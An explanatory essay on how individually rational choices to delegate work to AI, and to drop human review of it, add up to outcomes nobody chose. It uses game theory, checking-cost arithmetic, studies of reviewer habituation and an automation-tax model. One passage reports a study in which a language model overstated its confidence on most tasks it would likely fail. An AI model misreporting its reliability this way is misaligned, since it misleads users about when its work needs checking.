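# How individually rational decisions to give AI more autonomy can add up to outcomes nobody chose

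## What it means for an outcome to be unchosen

An unchosen outcome is one that nobody aimed at, produced by many separate decisions that each made sense for whoever made them. Overfishing is an example, since each crew has good reason to fish, but together the crews deplete the fishery. Social scientists call this a collective action problem, meaning that the participants' choices are individually rational but they would all prefer a different result. AI raises problems of this kind because people, firms and governments each decide for themselves how much work and judgment to hand to AI systems. Delegation means handing a task or decision to such a system, and it deepens as people check fewer of the system's actions. Autonomy is how much the system may do without a person's approval.

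Suppose four rival firms sell payroll software. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, write most of the code, and an engineer at each firm has to approve each change before it reaches customers. One firm removes the approval step and starts shipping features in days instead of weeks. After losing some contracts, a second firm does the same, and the other two follow. A year later, all four ship at the same speed, so none has an edge, and wrong payslips are more common. Each manager could defend the decision to a board, but none of them wanted more wrong payslips.

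The firms are invented, but real companies have cut back the approval step. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI whose agents wrote a product of about a million lines of code. People on the team may review a proposed change but do not have to, and agents do almost all of the reviewing. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes software at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, that sorts each change by risk and asks for approval from two people, one or none. Both teams say they cut back human review because there is more code than people have time to read, and Lopopolo adds that waiting does more harm than mistakes, which are easy to correct. Neither account gives a competitor's behaviour as a reason.

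The evidence for the competitive motive is weaker. In a survey of 804 senior decision-makers reported in Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), 90% said they deploy agents faster than their security teams can evaluate or govern them. The press release attributes this to competitive pressure. Rubrik, which sells tools for monitoring agents and undoing their mistakes, supported the research.

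### The games

A simple game theory model shows the payroll firms' problem. It has two firms, A and B, instead of four, and measures outcomes in millions of profit a year. Suppose that a firm without the approval step saves more in salaries and delay than it loses through its own errors, while its rival loses orders and customers who no longer trust payroll software in general. The rival's losses are an externality, which is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people other than the one who chooses.

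| | Effect on the firm that drops the step | Effect on its rival | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the approval step | +2 | −3 | −1 |

A manager who answers only for the firm's own profit sees the +2. If each firm earns 5 while both keep the step, firm A's position looks like this:

| Firm A's profit | B keeps the step | B drops the step |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the step | 5 | 2 |
| A drops the step | 7 | 4 |

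Dropping the step earns A an extra 2 in either column. It is a dominant strategy, a choice that is best for an actor whatever the others do, and A can settle on it without giving any thought to B's plans. B faces the same numbers, which gives the full game (A's profit first):

| | B keeps the step | B drops the step |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the step | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| A drops the step | 7, 2 | 4, 4 |

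This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone's dominant strategy leads to a result that is worse for all than mutual restraint. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prison sentences to make it easier for psychologists to follow. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) applies the same payoff ordering to two people who either check AI output where needed or pass it on to save time.

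The firms end up at 4 each because that is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no one gains by changing their own choice alone. Going through the four outcomes one at a time makes this plain:

| Outcome | Profits of A and B | Who gains by switching alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the step | 5, 5 | Either firm (5 to 7) |
| Only A drops it | 7, 2 | B (2 to 4) |
| Only B drops it | 2, 7 | A (2 to 4) |
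| Both drop it | 4, 4 | Neither |

Suppose the market differs in one respect: customers leave a firm that stands out as careless, but only while human approval is the norm. Once that norm has gone, they stop asking about approval, and a firm that still requires it is just slower than its competitors.

| | B keeps the step | B drops the step |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the step | 5, 5 | 1, 4 |
| A drops the step | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

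Neither firm now has a dominant strategy. A does best by keeping the step if B keeps it and dropping it if B drops it. This is a coordination game, which has several equilibria (here two, with payoffs of 5 each and 3 each), and each actor's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. With these numbers, A should keep the step only if it thinks the chance that B will keep it is greater than two in three.

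The two games need different remedies. In the coordination game a meeting may be enough, because a firm that believes its rival's promise to keep the step earns most by keeping it too. The firms still need some trust, since even a firm that plans to drop the step is better off if its rival keeps it (4 against 3), and so has a motive to promise falsely. Hila expects talk to work best in small groups, where communication is easy and letting the others down has serious consequences. In the prisoner's dilemma the same meeting achieves nothing. Even if firm A believes B's promise, it can earn 7 instead of 5 by breaking the agreement, and B can work this out too. Something has to change the payoffs. A fine of 3 for dropping the step would reduce the 7 to 4 and the 4 to 1, making it a dominant strategy to keep the step. Repeated dealings can also work if each firm can see what the other does, because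 cheating gains a firm 2 once but loses it 1 in every later year in which the rival retaliates. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) applies the argument to firms that replace workters with AI, where automation is a dominant strategy and no voluntary agreement to hold back is self-enforcing.

A payroll manager who removes the step because other firms have is in a coordination game, since in a prisoner's dilemma the manager would have removed it anyway. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, took a similar position on autonomous weapons, saying he thought the United States would pursue them only if its adversaries did and gained an operational advantage. If both sides think this way, mutual reassurance could work. By contrast, the teams in the OpenAI and Anthropic accounts cut back human approval for reasons of their own, as actors with a dominant strategy would. A survey answer that mentions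 "competitive pressure" fits either game, so a regulator cannot use it to decide whether to convene a meeting or write a rule. Real industries probably mix the two, with a first mover who would act regardless and followers who would have preferred to wait.

### A test in three parts

It is easy to call any bad result "unchosen", so the word needs a test. Three conditions seem to capture it:

- each step was reasonable on the chooser's own information and aims;
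- no one aimed at the total;
- most of the people affected would prefer an alternative that they could actually reach.

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the outcome in the payroll case counts as unchosen. Each firm gained 2 by its own move, but neither wanted both firms to end up with 4. A better outcome was possible, because both firms had been in that position a year earlier.

An engineer might mean to give an agent access to a test database, give it the live one by mistake, and lose the customers' records. Nobody wanted that outcome either, but it came from a step the engineer would recognize as a mistake, and more care from that one person would have prevented it. A gang that uses synthetic voices to trick employees into paying false invoices may be making perfectly rational choices, but the result fails the test because the gang intended it.

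Some cases inside companies are harder to classify. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data from the firm Faros AI on 22,000 developers, which show that the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31.3% as teams moved from low to high use of AI. Osmani finds this figure the hardest to dismiss "because nobody chose it"; reviewers could not keep up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling the changes merged per engineer. The company reached the target in the tenth month, but the load on each reviewer also doubled, and automated review overtook human review in coverage within months. The officer presumably did not intend to overload reviewers. But the officer could relax the target without any competitor's agreement, so this is first a management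 problem. It becomes a collective problem if rivals' output stops the officer from relaxing the target.

Most disputes will be about whether a better alternative exists. Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues that agents can now serve every stated purpose of code review faster and more cheaply than people can. If that is right, firms that drop human review have lost nothing worth having. Anthropic's own figures give this some support. Osmani, Lunt and Wang report that between June and September 2026 merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. If changes had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reversals would still have risen by a fifth, and reversals reflect only the faults that somebody noticed. Even so, these figures don't look like a decline in quality from inside the company.

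Firms also do not always delegate more over time. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026), written for VentureBeat, reports surveys of firms with autonomous agents. The share of these firms that let some changes go live on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Differences in who answered may explain part of such a large drop in one month, but it is still some evidence against the view that no firm can hold back.

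### From commons to structural risk

The economist Mancur Olson gave the problem its modern form in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), whose argument depends on the size of the group. Suppose a safety measure costs one firm 1 and brings the whole industry benefits worth 6, spread evenly. In an industry of three firms, the one that pays gets 2 back and will go ahead. In an industry of ten, it gets 0.6 back and will not, even though the total benefit is the same. Olson concluded that small groups serve their common interests better than large ones, and that large groups have to compel their members to contribute.

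Garrett Hardin's essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) applies the same reasoning to harm. A herder who adds an animal to a shared pasture gets all of the animal's value and bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder adds animals until the pasture fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore discusses the tragedy of the commons alongside the many-player prisoner's dilemma. Elinor Ostrom objected that real communities often do better than this. According to Hila's summary of *Governing the Commons*, people who deal with each other repeatedly and can talk come to favour those who reciprocate over those who simply maximise their own gain. Her objection is strongest where the users of a resource know each other, which is seldom true of the firms and individuals who use AI.

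Thomas Schelling showed that a collective outcome can be very different from what the people producing it wanted. In the best-known model from *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978, reissued in 2006), households want only a modest share of neighbours like themselves, yet their moves produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. (Mark Granovetter later worked out how such cascades depend on the distribution of individual thresholds.) *The Schelling Model* (2012), an admiring note on the model, says that it has "absolutely nothing to do with" how racial segregation in America actually arose. Laws, lenders and restrictive contracts played a large part in that, and the people behind them wanted the result. A model can prove that an outcome could arise without anyone wanting it, but historians and investigators have to establish whether a particular outcome did.

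Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, applied this idea to AI. Analysts at the time mostly divided the dangers into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and misuse, in which a person uses it unethically. In both cases a single agent, a careless engineer or a malicious user, could have made the harm much less likely by acting differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, which comes from the incentives and environment that a technology creates and stays about the same even if one agent behaves differently. Their example is the European railway system of 1914. The trains ran as their builders intended, but the interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which on one contested reading helped to start and widen the First World War.

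Their AI example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, at a time when a new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Leaving the brake on would have saved that pedestrian, so the death was an accident by the single-agent criterion, but the pressure on the engineers was structural and would have been there for whoever held their jobs.

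*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, still uses the category. It defines structural risks as harms that arise when several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and that no change to one person's behaviour or one system's safeguards would have prevented, but it focuses on misuse and misalignment. *How are AI agents used?* (March 2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can call on, describes the structural risks of agents as still mostly theoretical.

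### What "individually rational" assumes

A decision is individually rational if the actor picks the option that best serves their aims, given their beliefs about the situation. The aims need not be selfish; for example, a hospital might delegate diagnosis to AI in order to treat more patients. The beliefs also don't have to be true, so a firm could rationally drop its approval step because of a rumour that its rivals have dropped theirs. Hila relaxes the assumption further and supposes that people with partial information settle for a good enough option, which is surely closer to how people use chatbots.

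The assumption is weakest when it treats a company as having a single set of aims. At Uber, the engineers were protecting their project, and perhaps their careers, and it is far from obvious that disabling the brake served the shareholders. Anyone applying the test has to specify whose aims count at each step.

Most of the time, separate choices add up to outcomes people like. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how humans might lose influence over institutions as AI replaces human participation, gives the example of coffee. Farmers, hauliers and baristas act mostly out of self-interest and none of them plans the whole process, yet customers can reliably buy a cup. This works to the extent that each party pays for what it uses, so that few costs fall on outsiders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any market for mutually beneficial exchange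 has to overcome or avoid the prisoner's dilemma, since buyer and seller could each gain by cheating the other. Contracts, courts and the hope of repeat business usually keep them from doing so.

The same forces can work on AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the value of a reliable product can change the result. If customers could see which payroll firm made fewer mistakes and easily switch to it, each firm would bear some of the loss of 3 that it now inflicts on its rival. Once a firm bore more than 2 of that loss, it would no longer benefit from dropping the approval step.

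## How one user or firm decides how much AI work to check

A payroll firm does not have to keep or drop its approval step for everything at once. It can ask of each change whether reading it is worth an engineer's time. Suppose that reading a change costs the firm $10 and reveals any error, and that a faulty change costs it $500 in repairs and refunds. If p is the chance that a change contains an error, the firm expects to lose 500p dollars on each change that nobody reads. It saves money by reading when 500p is more than 10, which means when p is above 2%. More generally, someone who counts only their own costs should check when

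p × own loss > cost of checking.

A faulty change also hurts the people who receive the wrong payslips. Suppose they lose $2,000 between them in late rent and bank charges. Counting everyone's losses, checking is worthwhile when

p × (own loss + others' losses) > cost of checking.

An error now costs $2,500 in all, so this holds whenever p is above 0.4%. Between 0.4% and 2% the firm saves money by not checking, but the people with the wrong payslips lose more than it saves. The table follows the firm as its AI agent improves:

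| Error rate | Does the firm check? | Cost to the firm per change | Cost to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Yes | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| 1.9% | No | $9.50 | $38 | $47.50 |
| 1% | No | $5 | $20 | $25 |
| 0.4% | No | $2 | $8 | $10 |
| 0.2% | No | $1 | $4 | $5 |

When an agent's error rate falls from 3% to 1%, the total cost of a change rises from $10 to $25, because the firm stops checking once the rate drops below 2% and no longer catches the errors. Further improvement then lowers the total, and below 0.4% it is less than it was with checks. Even then, the people with the wrong payslips are worse off than when the firm caught everything.

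Real reviewers miss some errors. If they catch 80%, each check prevents less loss, and the firm's threshold for checking rises to an error rate of 2.5%. At an error rate of 3%, the firm still checks, and 0.6% of changes go out faulty. The total cost is then $25 a change ($10 for the check and $15 in losses), the same as for an unchecked agent with a 1% error rate. If the agent improves and the firm stops checking, more errors reach customers than before when the new error rate is higher than the old rate multiplied by the share of errors reviewers missed, so dropping reviewers does less harm if they were missing more.

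If the firm also ships four times as many changes once nobody has to read them, other people's losses at 1% are $80 for every $20 in the table, although the extra changes presumably benefit customers too.

The loss from an error and the effort of checking vary a great deal from task to task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists the features of a task that should affect how closely anyone supervises it. Three of them fit the rule directly. Criticality raises the loss from an error, reversibility lowers it, and verifiability reduces the effort of checking (a formal proof is easy to check, but open-ended research is not). An error that the firm can reverse may still have effects on other people that it cannot. For example, an engineer can undo a faulty payroll change in minutes, but an employee who was not paid on time may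 already have missed a rent payment.

### Guessing the error rate

The rule assumes that the firm knows p, but often it has to guess. A firm that believes its agent's error rate is 1% when it is actually 3% will stop checking, and will lose an average of $15 per change to save $10. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this kind of misjudgement, with workers' beliefs about the AI's ability determining how much effort they make, and so whether a better system improves the joint result. Stopping also makes the mistake harder to discover, because the firm no longer learns the error rate from reading changes and hears only about the errors that lead to complaints.

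A user or firm that relies on an agent's stated confidence to decide how much to check has reason to be careful, because the agent may exaggerate. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model a user who can do a task alone or pay a fee to delegate it. If the result is worth 100, the effort of doing it alone is 40 and the fee is 10, then working alone yields 60, and the user should delegate only if the agent's chance of success is above 70%. The agent earns its fee whether or not it succeeds. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reports cannot be an equilibrium when the game has two rounds. If the user believed every report, they would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without damaging its reputation.

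Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's position and gave it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculated that the distorted reports eliminated 68% of the gains from delegating, and that most of that loss would remain however well the user understood the game, because the reports no longer contained the information the user needed. How far this applies to commercial assistants depends on whether their training rewards them for being used. The researchers think training on human feedback can create such an incentive without anyone intending it.

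Some users skip the estimates and hand over everything. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows that to prefer the AI's choice on every problem that might come up, a person needs near-perfect agreement with its values and must also defer to its beliefs. Delegating one kind of task requires much less. For example, people use financial advisers whose fees they resent, because the advice is better than their own judgment. The requirement for handing over a whole stream of unknown problems falls in between, since the person only has to expect the AI to do better on average. That is a reasonable bet for many users, but the average has to include the rare problem on which the AI does something disastrous.

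### Paying other people to check

At most firms, an employee checks the AI's work, and the manager cannot see how carefully they read it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 that this checking gets harder to manage as AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose the payroll firm pays its reviewer a bonus for every approved change that turns out to be correct, and that reading a change carefully takes effort the reviewer values at $10. A reviewer who approves everything unread still gets the bonus whenever the agent was right. Careful reading raises the chance of a bonus only by the error rate, p, so it is worthwhile for the reviewer only if p times the bonus is at least $10. The bonus therefore has to be about $333 at an error rate of 3%, $1,000 at 1%, and $10,000 at 0.1%. The firm would also have to pay it on practically every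 change, since practically every change is correct, and no firm would do this to avoid a loss of $500.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) generalize this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises linearly with accuracy and workers are indifferent to risk, the expected payment needed to sustain any given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. The payment still grows without limit under more elaborate schemes, including spot checks and bonuses for overall accuracy, although the bound they prove for the general case grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p.

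These proofs rest on two assumptions that a firm might be able to avoid. The first is that pay can never fall below zero, which rules out large fines for missed errors. The second is that pay depends only on whether the final output was right, not on whether the reviewer had corrected it. A bounty for each genuine correction would remove the second assumption. At an error rate of 1%, the firm would pay a $1,000 bounty on one change in a hundred, or an average of $10 per change. The firm would have to confirm that each correction was genuine, and the reviewer would have to accept very irregular pay.

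As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose that the firm plant errors in a small share of the AI's output and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one fixed. If 5% of changes contain a planted error and the bonus is $200, careful reading earns the reviewer $10 a change on average, however reliable the AI has become. The planted errors have to look like the AI's natural mistakes, or reviewers will learn to spot them and skim the rest.

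This solves the manager's problem but not the public's. Careful checking still costs the firm $10 a change, so a firm that bears only $500 of the loss has no reason to pay for it once the error rate falls below 2%. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, lists what rational managers may do instead: delay adopting the better AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. It also recommends AI that is predictably good at some tasks and bad at others, so that people know where to look. Under the rule, a reviewer who can tell tasks with a 10% error rate from those with a 0.1% error rate checks only the first group.

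### How habits form and spread

Few people work out an expected loss before they accept a chatbot's answer. Hila describes them as following one of five strategies, from the most reflective to the least:

| Strategy | What the user does with AI output |
|---|---|
| Reflective augmentation | Looks for objections, and accepts a conclusion only after working through the reasons |
| Collaborative synthesis | Sets goals and constraints, then refines drafts over several rounds |
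| Supervisory verification | Checks facts, sources and consistency before using anything |
| Selective offloading | Switches among the other four according to the stakes |
| Instrumental delegation | Accepts by default, unless an error becomes obvious |

Selective offloading is the strategy closest to the checking rule. Users move between strategies depending on how competent the AI seems, how noticeable its errors are and how burdensome checking feels. Their history with the system and their disposition also affect the choice. Hila writes this as a function that gives the probability of each strategy at the next use, but does not specify its form, so it yields no numerical predictions.

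It yields three paths that Hila considers plausible. People who want to understand a subject delegate more as their trust grows, then pull back when they run into errors. Cautious people start by checking everything and gradually come to check only what matters. People who mainly want output drift towards accepting answers by default, and may stay there because fluent answers hide the errors that would have changed their minds. This third path shares a weakness with the payroll firm that stopped reading, since errors should prompt people to start checking again, but somebody has to check to find them.

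Individual habits shape group outcomes in three ways. The simplest is addition, where the result depends on how many people have each habit, although people who use the same system may all accept the same error. Second, people copy one another. A worker who sees colleagues producing twice as much may stop checking in order to keep up, while a team that openly discusses how to use AI may come to expect its members to check. Third, institutions can change people's incentives through audits, penalties and rules about disclosing where work came from.

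Hila adds a formula in which the benefit of delegating when n other people do it equals quality divided by effort, plus a gain from doing what everyone else does, which grows with n. If quality falls as n rises, because errors spread and people lose the skill to evaluate what they are given, this gain can keep people delegating even as quality relative to effort shrinks. But Hila assumes the fall in quality, as well as the paths and the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, without data or a simulation to support them. The checking rule and the result on pay do follow from their premises, but they describe people who calculate, so neither approach establishes how people behave.

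### What users do

The best evidence comes from programming, and much of it from one company. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks for permission before each action. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Some of the rise may come from people who never liked the default and eventually changed it.

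People were also less involved in harder work. On Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, people had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Complex tasks presumably go wrong more often, but approving each step of a long task takes a lot of time and effort, which raises the threshold for checking.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by the summer, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Users who saw the prompts approved 97% of them. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they seem to save their attention for decisions where they have something to add.

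The same article describes a more worrying experiment, in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and under the checking rule they would not be expected to look hard. The rule does not explain why the rate fell during a session, since the stakes stayed the same, and fatigue or habit is a better explanation.

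Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. If reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, a $10 check is worthwhile only if the error rate exceeds 2.9%, even counting everybody's losses. An automated check that costs almost nothing is worthwhile at nearly any error rate, but if many people share it, it can fail for all of them at once.

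Reviewers of finished code show a similar drift over a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Their approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so they had not become more lenient in general. The shift followed each reviewer's experience rather than the calendar, which is evidence against the explanation that the agents were improving. The code changes also stayed about the same size, which suggests they were not getting easier to review, but size is only a rough guide to difficulty. Reviewers might also write fewer comments because they have learned where agents go wrong.

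Over-reliance on AI also occurs outside programming. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) describe people systematically following AI advice even where their own judgment would have served them better. They attribute this to how people's incentives are set up.

### Supervising less or supervising differently

Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and intervening when it goes wrong. It therefore argues against any rule requiring a person to approve every action.

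This is plausible, and a manager who trusts a good employee does much the same. But interruptions are an imperfect measure of supervision. When Anthropic sorted the reasons for them, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had what they needed. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder work, and that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run it to see whether it works.

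Better evidence comes from how people delegate when they know the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. In sessions where the user seemed to be an expert on the task, each instruction set off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Sessions by users at intermediate level or above ended in verified success 28–33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices, so delegating more per instruction went with better results. However, Claude rated users' expertise from the transcripts, partly by what they asked it to verify, so people who checked well were more likely to be counted as experts.

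Researchers at Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab found a similar pattern in an independent study of conversations from April and May 2026, which Anthropic hosted on its own usage data. People set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and they usually adapted what Claude produced instead of using it word for word. But over half of the conversations involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo. A user who steers such work carefully is still pursuing their own ends, and has no more reason to count other people's losses than the payroll firm has to count the $2,000 that somebody else would lose.

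## When the cost of automating falls on everyone: a worked model

When a firm replaces workers with AI, those workers have less to spend, and every business that sold to them loses revenue. Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University modelled this effect in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026). They conclude that competing firms will automate more than is good for their own profits, even if they all foresee the loss of customers.

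### The model

In this model, a sector has N equal firms, each with the same number of tasks. A task costs w in wages if a person does it and c if AI does it, so automating it saves s = w − c.

Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's own products. A worker who loses a task recovers a fraction η of the wage, through a new job or through benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces the sector's sales by

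ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

The firms sell the same product at the same price, so each gets 1/N of the sector's sales. A firm that automates a task loses only ℓ/N from that decision, and its rivals lose the rest.

Firms begin with the tasks that are easiest to hand over. If a firm has already automated a share α of its tasks, the next one costs it kα in integration work, where k stands for friction. Compared with no automation, the firm's profit per task position changes by

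sα − ℓ × (average α of all firms) − kα²/2.

The firm continues until the next task costs as much as it saves, which happens when kα = s − ℓ/N. Firms that decided together would count the whole of ℓ. This gives three formulas:

| | Share of tasks automated |
|---|---|
| What competing firms choose | (s − ℓ/N)/k |
| What is best for their joint profit | (s − ℓ)/k |
| Gap | ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k |

These formulas hold when both shares lie between 0 and 1, which requires s > ℓ and s − ℓ/N < k. If s is below ℓ/N, no firm automates. If s lies between ℓ/N and ℓ, firms automate some tasks even though they would maximize their joint profit by automating none.

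For example, let there be five firms, with a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.30, and k = 1. Workers spend half their income in the sector and recover 30% of the income they lose. Then s is 0.70 and ℓ is 0.35. Each firm bears a fifth of the lost sales, or 0.07, and automates 63% of its tasks, although the firms would jointly do best at 35%. Each firm's profit rises by about 0.022 per task position, compared with 0.061 at the joint optimum. For a position that pays $50,000 a year, those gains are about $1,100 and $3,100.

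"Jointly best" here means best for the owners. Workers as a group lose income in both cases, keeping 56% of their original income when firms automate 63% of tasks and about 76% when firms automate 35%.

### Why foresight does not help

A manager at one of the five firms might understand all of this and wonder whether to stop at 35%. The table gives the firm's gain per task position, depending on what the other four do:

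| | Rivals automate 35% | Rivals automate 63% |
|---|---|---|
| Firm automates 35% | 0.061 | −0.017 |
| Firm automates 63% | 0.100 | 0.022 |

Automating 63% earns the firm an extra 0.039 in either column, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. A better forecast of the lost sales would not change the manager's choice, because most of the firm's loss comes from its rivals' decisions, which it does not control. If it holds back alone, it ends up poorer than it would have been without AI.

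Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, reads the model as Marx's theory of coercive competition in the language of conventional economics. Marx held that competition forces firms into choices that are rational for each firm but undermine the conditions they all depend on. The model does resemble Marx's theory, but its algebra also gives the size of the excess automation and the conditions under which it disappears.

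One such condition is monopoly. A single firm gets all of the sector's sales, so it bears the whole of ℓ and stops at 35% without any rule. The excess grows as the market divides:

| Number of firms | Lost sales that the firm bears, per task | Share automated | Gain per task position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 35% | 0.061 |
| 2 | 0.175 | 52.5% | 0.046 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 63% | 0.022 |
| 20 | 0.0175 | 68% | 0.006 |
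| Very many | Almost 0 | 70% | Almost 0 |

This means the problem should be worst in fragmented industries, rather than among the dominant technology companies that get most of the attention. It is not an argument for monopolies, which can harm customers in other ways.

Cheaper AI can widen the gap. If AI costs 0.93 per task, automating a task saves a firm 0.07 but loses it the same amount in sales, so nobody automates. As the cost falls to 0.65, the share of tasks that firms automate rises from zero to 28%. The jointly best share stays at zero, because automating a task loses the sector as much in sales as it saves. Each firm is then worse off by 0.039 per position than it was before AI became worth using. If AI gets cheaper still, both shares rise together and the gap stays at 28 percentage points. Lower friction also widens the gap, which in the main example is 35 points when k is 0.8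 instead of 1.

If AI produces more per task than a person, firms have a second motive to automate, because a firm that produces more takes sales from its rivals. If each position initially brings in sales of 1.2 and AI produces 10% more per task, the five firms automate about 70% of tasks, while the share that maximises their joint profit remains 35%. All five expand equally, so no firm's market share changes.

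### Which policies change the decision

Falk and Tsoukalas test a policy by whether it changes what a firm gains or loses from automating one more task. Most of the popular proposals fail:

| Policy in the example | Firms automate | Jointly best | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 35% | 28 points |
| Basic income | 63% | 35% | 28 points |
| Tax on profits | 63% | 35% | 28 points |
| Workers receive half of profits | 61% | 35% | 26 points |
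| Displaced workers recover 65% of their income instead of 30% | 66.5% | 52.5% | 14 points |
| Four of the five firms agree to hold back | 46% on average | 35% | 11 points |
| Tax of 0.28 per automated task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

A basic income gives everyone more to spend, so all the firms sell more. But a firm still saves 0.70 and loses 0.07 in sales on each task it automates, so it makes the same choice. Higher profits may even attract new firms, which raises N and widens the gap. Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, accepts the automation tax but disputes the finding on basic income. That finding covers only unconditional payments, which Falk and Tsoukalas agree raise living standards. Money that goes only to displaced workers, such as wage insurance, does raise η and reduce the gap.

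A tax on profits takes the same fraction of profit whatever a firm chooses, so the most profitable choice before the tax is still the most profitable after it. Profit sharing has a small effect because workers spend some of their share in the sector, but no firm would volunteer for it. A firm that gives its workers a dollar gets back 10 cents in sales, because the workers spend half of it in the sector and four-fifths of that goes to rivals.

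Bargaining between firms is difficult because each would rather stay out of an agreement that the others join. If four firms agree to maximise their joint profit, they automate 42% of tasks and gain 0.044 per position. The fifth firm stays at 63% and gains 0.081, more than the 0.061 it would get by joining. The threat of retaliation might otherwise hold an agreement together, but it is weakened because firms cannot easily see how much their rivals have automated and have little reason to reverse automation they have already paid for. Workers can bargain for severance pay, which narrows the gap, but most of the lost sales fall on other firms outside the negotiation.

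The tax works because it charges each firm for the harm its automation does to the others. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. In the example, the tax is 0.35 × 4/5 = 0.28 per automated task, or 40% of what the firm saves. The tax reduces the saving to 0.42, and the firm still loses 0.07 in sales, so it stops automating at 35%.

Whether the owners benefit depends on how the government uses the tax revenue. At 35% automation, each firm pays 0.098 in tax per task position, which is more than the 0.061 it gains from automating. If the government returns the money to the firms in equal lump sums, they keep the full 0.061. Falk and Tsoukalas think it more natural to spend the money on displaced workers, through transfers or retraining. That would lower the tax needed later, but in the meantime the owners could be worse off than with no tax. Firms may therefore not support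 the tax, even though restraint raises their joint profits.

A government would also have to decide what counts as an automated task and count how many each firm has. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll and procurement records, and argue that even a poorly targeted tax would help. They warn that a country acting alone could drive automation abroad.

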